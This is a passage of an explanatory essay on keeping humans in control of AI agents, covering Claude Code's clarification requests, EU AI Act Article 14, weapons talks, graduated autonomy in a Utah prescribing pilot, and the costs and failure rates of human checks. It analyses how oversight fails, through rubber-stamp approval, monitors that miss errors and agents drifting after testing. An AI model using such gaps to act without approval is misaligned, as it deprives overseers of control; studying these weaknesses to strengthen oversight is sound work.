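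### When a team brings decisions back to people

Agents do stop to ask people for input. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for approval or confirmation in another 11%. Nobody checked whether it stopped at the right moments, and the figures predate Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default.

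Later agents also catch earlier ones' mistakes. Ma and colleagues report that 96 errors arose during handovers in the discount simulation, and that the workflow stopped 60 of them before they reached the customer. Counting only the errors inside the team would therefore have overstated the harm. The researchers then changed all five of their simulated workflows, for instance by adding an independent check of the evidence before an official report. The original failures recurred in 3 of 100 new runs. They tested these repairs on one model, and each repair addressed a failure they had already diagnosed, so new kinds of failure could be harder to prevent. But many failures evidently came from the way the work was organised, which an organisation can change while still using a team of agents.

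An orchestrator could even improve human approval. The online shop's three sub-agents faced at least three choices that deserved a person's attention: how to recognise a duplicate, whether to delete the old records, and when to send out new numbers. A manager who answers each agent separately might approve the deletion without knowing that the rule for matching duplicates is doubtful. An orchestrator could collect the questions first and present them together, with the options and what each would affect, and the manager could settle them in a quarter of an hour.

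No experiment has tested whether orchestrators do this well, but two findings about single agents make it plausible. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands, and volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when a prompt showed how an action would combine with earlier steps. The orchestrator would still decide which questions to include, and if it left out the 400 doubtful matches, the manager would again decide without knowing about them. Collecting questions also takes time. If the data agent has its question ready at nine and the partner agent not until noon, asking both at once makes the data agent wait three hours. A designer who wants to keep the team busy therefore has a reason to let the data agent go ahead without an answer.

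## Laws and designs that keep a human decision, 2024 to 2026

A designer who doesn't want agents to wait for a person can leave the person out, unless a law forbids it. Since 2024 governments have adopted or debated several rules that call for human control of machines. Some would require a person to examine each case and be free to refuse it, while others would require only that a person be able to step in.

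### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The broadest of these rules is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking.

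Most of these are powers to intervene, so Article 14 generally requires the means for veto control, not approval. A lender's software could turn down a thousand loan applications before anyone looked at one, and Article 14 would allow this if a competent person could monitor the software and reverse its decisions. (EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that a machine makes entirely alone.)

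Article 14 does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

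The second person's value depends on the two reviewers judging "separately". Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will miss only 4%. If the second simply agrees with the first, they will still miss 20%. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would show two signatures whether or not the reviewers judged independently. To tell the cases apart, an experiment could slip known false matches into the queue and count how many both reviewers confirm.

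EU or national law can also waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. One practical argument for this exemption is that officers who have stopped someone in the street cannot easily wait for a colleague elsewhere to study a photograph. But a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest, so the exemption covers some of the cases where a second opinion would matter most.

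None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products listed in Annex I.

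### Green's objection and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could override the machine, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to do something they are bad at. People tend to defer to software, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

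Green thinks such a policy can be more harmful than having none, because it makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable. Suppose a city council would never let face recognition software trigger arrests by itself, but agrees to buy it if two officers must confirm each match. If the officers confirm nearly everything, the city ends up using the software but catching few of its errors, and the officers can be blamed for the rest.

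Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would move the main human decision from individual cases to the purchase, when refusing is still easy.

One reply is that people who fail without training, time or good information might succeed with them. Article 14 reflects this view, although people can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. Another reply is that people do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other jobs a person might have in an automated process, such as explaining a decision, answering for it, or slowing the process down. Someone refused asylum may reasonably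 want a person to have considered the case, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes.

The second reply does not justify nominal approval, because an official who has not examined a case cannot explain it, and one who cannot change the outcome can only take the blame. An agency can test the first reply, and Green's proposal would require that test before people depended on the system. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both would reject a rule that adds a person without checking what the person can do.

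### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a commitment in 2022 that also covered human involvement in the steps critical to informing that decision.

The difference matters because AI could influence a launch without ordering one. Suppose software reads the radar and satellite data, reports an attack with 98% confidence and ranks three responses. A president with six minutes to choose still makes the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but has little chance to question the warning. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet alarm in 1983 because he knew something about how a real attack would look, but a leader who sees only a summary may have no such grounds for doubt.

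The Lima statement is also a political declaration with no inspections. A permissive action link can stop a crew from using a weapon without authorization, but no comparable device lets Beijing or Washington check how the other makes its decisions. The commitment is still believable because neither government gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. It would be harder to keep if one side feared that an attack could kill its leaders before they responded. That fear led Eisenhower to delegate authority in advance.

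### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that defines such weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia had forced negotiators to drop a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites a Washington Post investigation.

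That requirement was the part of the text closest to an approval requirement. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary by China's state news agency of the same investigation, adds that the two countries removed demands for weapons to work predictably and reliably. They made the changes on the last day, in a closed meeting with the cameras off. Each had brought about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations had a formal right to object to every change but little time to do so, and they could not keep up with the edits. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

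The members met again in November for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

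Because members decide by consensus, any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. The account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, appeared in a newsletter published by an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, supporters had given up the promise of a binding protocol, but the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer included the phrase, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

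A group of government experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

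Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the Convention. Supporters of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines negotiated it that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and put some pressure on others, but it would leave the countries that blocked the November mandate free to remove human decisions. Its drafters would also have to define human review precisely enough to exclude nominal approval.

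### Approval that loosens with experience

Companies and regulators have been trying a more flexible arrangement, in which people approve everything at first and less as a system proves reliable. The Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls this graduated autonomy (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It holds that nobody can approve every action of an agent that takes long chains of steps, and that people should instead decide at set points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also recommends that developers use an agent's performance data to judge when to relax approval.

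The document also quotes Singapore's guidance for AI agents, which lists four reasons to stop for a human decision: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour, or a limit the user has set. When an agent delegates to sub-agents, Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the orchestrator responsible for keeping oversight coherent. They find that several companies have independently developed similar designs. That shows the designs are practical, but it is weaker evidence that the designs are safe, because the companies share an interest in fewer interruptions.

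Utah is testing a simple version in medicine. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Approval requirement |
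| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Correction after the fact |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Delegation in advance, with spot checks |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limit probably protects patients as much as the physician does, because most mistakes will cause irritation or fail to clear the acne, and the patient can stop using the cream. The same schedule would be reckless for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

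A hundred patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If the AI made a harmful mistake in 1% of prescriptions, it would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without one. Even with no harmful mistakes in 500 patients, the rate could be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The record is also reliable only if the physician checks carefully. Suppose the AI prescribes wrongly for 5% of patients, and the physician notices about 14% of these errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers noticed. The physician would then have an even chance of finding nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. An approver who signs without reading therefore lets errors through and also produces a clean record that justifies less checking. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage, and cancelling them before they reached a patient,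 would show how reliable the record is.

### What would tighten approval again

The number of patients only goes up, so a schedule based on that number alone can loosen control but never restore it. The Singapore Consensus has the same gap. Its guidance on human oversight has developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval, but it includes no matching criterion for restoring it. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues explain that such a criterion is necessary because an agent that keeps memories and works in changing surroundings may stop behaving as it did when it passed its tests. They recommend watching for this drift with tools that do not rely on the agent's own reports.

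Loosening control also makes that evidence scarcer. If the Utah system reached 200 prescriptions a week, with a physician checking 20 of them, and a software update raised the rate of harmful mistakes from 0.5% to 2%, each weekly sample would have a one-in-three chance of including a mistake. The physician would need about three weeks on average to see the first one, and the AI would have made about 12 by then. That one mistake would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, since about one weekly sample in ten would have contained a mistake even before the update.

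The pilot could restore full approval whenever the physician found two mistakes within four weeks. This rule would trigger in 48% of four-week periods after the update, compared with 6% at the old error rate. A larger sample would detect the change more reliably but take more of the physician's time.

Some events justify tighter approval before anyone counts mistakes. A new version of the model, a longer list of drugs or a different group of patients makes the old record less relevant, so the physician could go back to approving each prescription for a while. The same should happen after one serious injury, even if it might be bad luck, because a few weeks of delay is acceptable in a pilot while someone investigates. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would provide evidence that does not come through the AI or the physician.

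Someone also has to act on the evidence. A schedule loosens approval automatically, but to tighten it a manager has to admit a problem, disappoint people used to quick answers, and find reviewers who may have moved to other work. If permission to operate with less approval expired every six months, the system would return to full approval unless its operator produced recent evidence for renewing that permission. The operator would also have to keep enough reviewers available to make that return possible.

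### Where to place an approval

A simple calculation can help to decide which actions deserve a person's attention:

value of a check = chance of harm × added catch rate × loss.

The added catch rate is the share of harmful actions that only this person would stop. In Anthropic's study, people caught 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier had let through, or 0.57%. As an illustration, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a $100,000 loss, and a check costs $5, then the check is worth 0.001 × 0.0057 × $100,000, or about $0.57. At those rates, the check would be worth its cost only if each harmful action caused a loss above roughly $880,000.

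The next table keeps the same assumptions and changes the reviewer. The first two rows use results from the study, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Added catch rate | Value of one check | Loss at which a $5 check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's testers, after the classifier | 0.57% | $0.57 | $880,000 |
| Study's testers, with no classifier | 13.6% | $13.58 | $37,000 |
| Expert who catches half of what the classifier misses | 5.5% | $5.51 | $91,000 |
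| Perfect reviewer, after the classifier | 11.0% | $11.02 | $45,000 |

The testers' checks would be worth over 20 times as much without the classifier, even though the testers would be no more careful. A company that adds a good automatic check therefore has a reason to remove routine human checks. The figure of six is small enough for chance to matter, so the true value of the testers' check could be anywhere from about $0.20 to $1.25.

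An attentive expert could do far better than the testers, who had nothing of their own at stake. An engineer who maintains a database may know that a folder labelled "old" holds the only copy of last year's invoices, which the classifier can't learn from the command. A second reader with only the classifier's information would tend to miss the same things it does. Nobody has measured how much an attentive expert adds to a classifier, so the 5.5% is a guess.

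Sending the expert fewer, riskier requests raises the value of each check further. Suppose the system refers one action in 50, and these include half of all the harmful ones. The share of requests that are harmful rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40, which makes each check worth about $138 and makes it easier for the expert to stay alert. The other half of the harmful actions never reach the expert, so the benefit depends on how well the system chooses which actions to refer.

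The cost of a check should include the time colleagues spend waiting for it. If ten colleagues, whose time is worth $60 an hour each, stand idle for six minutes, the cost rises from $5 to $65. For the expert who sees every kind of action, the loss needed to justify a check then rises from $91,000 to nearly $1.2 million. For the expert who sees only the riskier requests, the loss needed is about $47,000 with waiting included, so a check is still worthwhile when $100,000 is at stake. Asking before the colleagues start work that depends on the answer would bring the cost back towards $5 without making the check less useful.

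The calculation leaves out the added cost of wrongly refused actions and the value of having someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. It also requires an estimate of the chance of harm, which may be wrong by a factor of ten or more for rare disasters. If harm were ten times as likely as assumed, the testers' check would be worth its cost for potential losses above $88,000 instead of $880,000. For a nuclear launch, there is no usable figure for either the chance of error or the loss.
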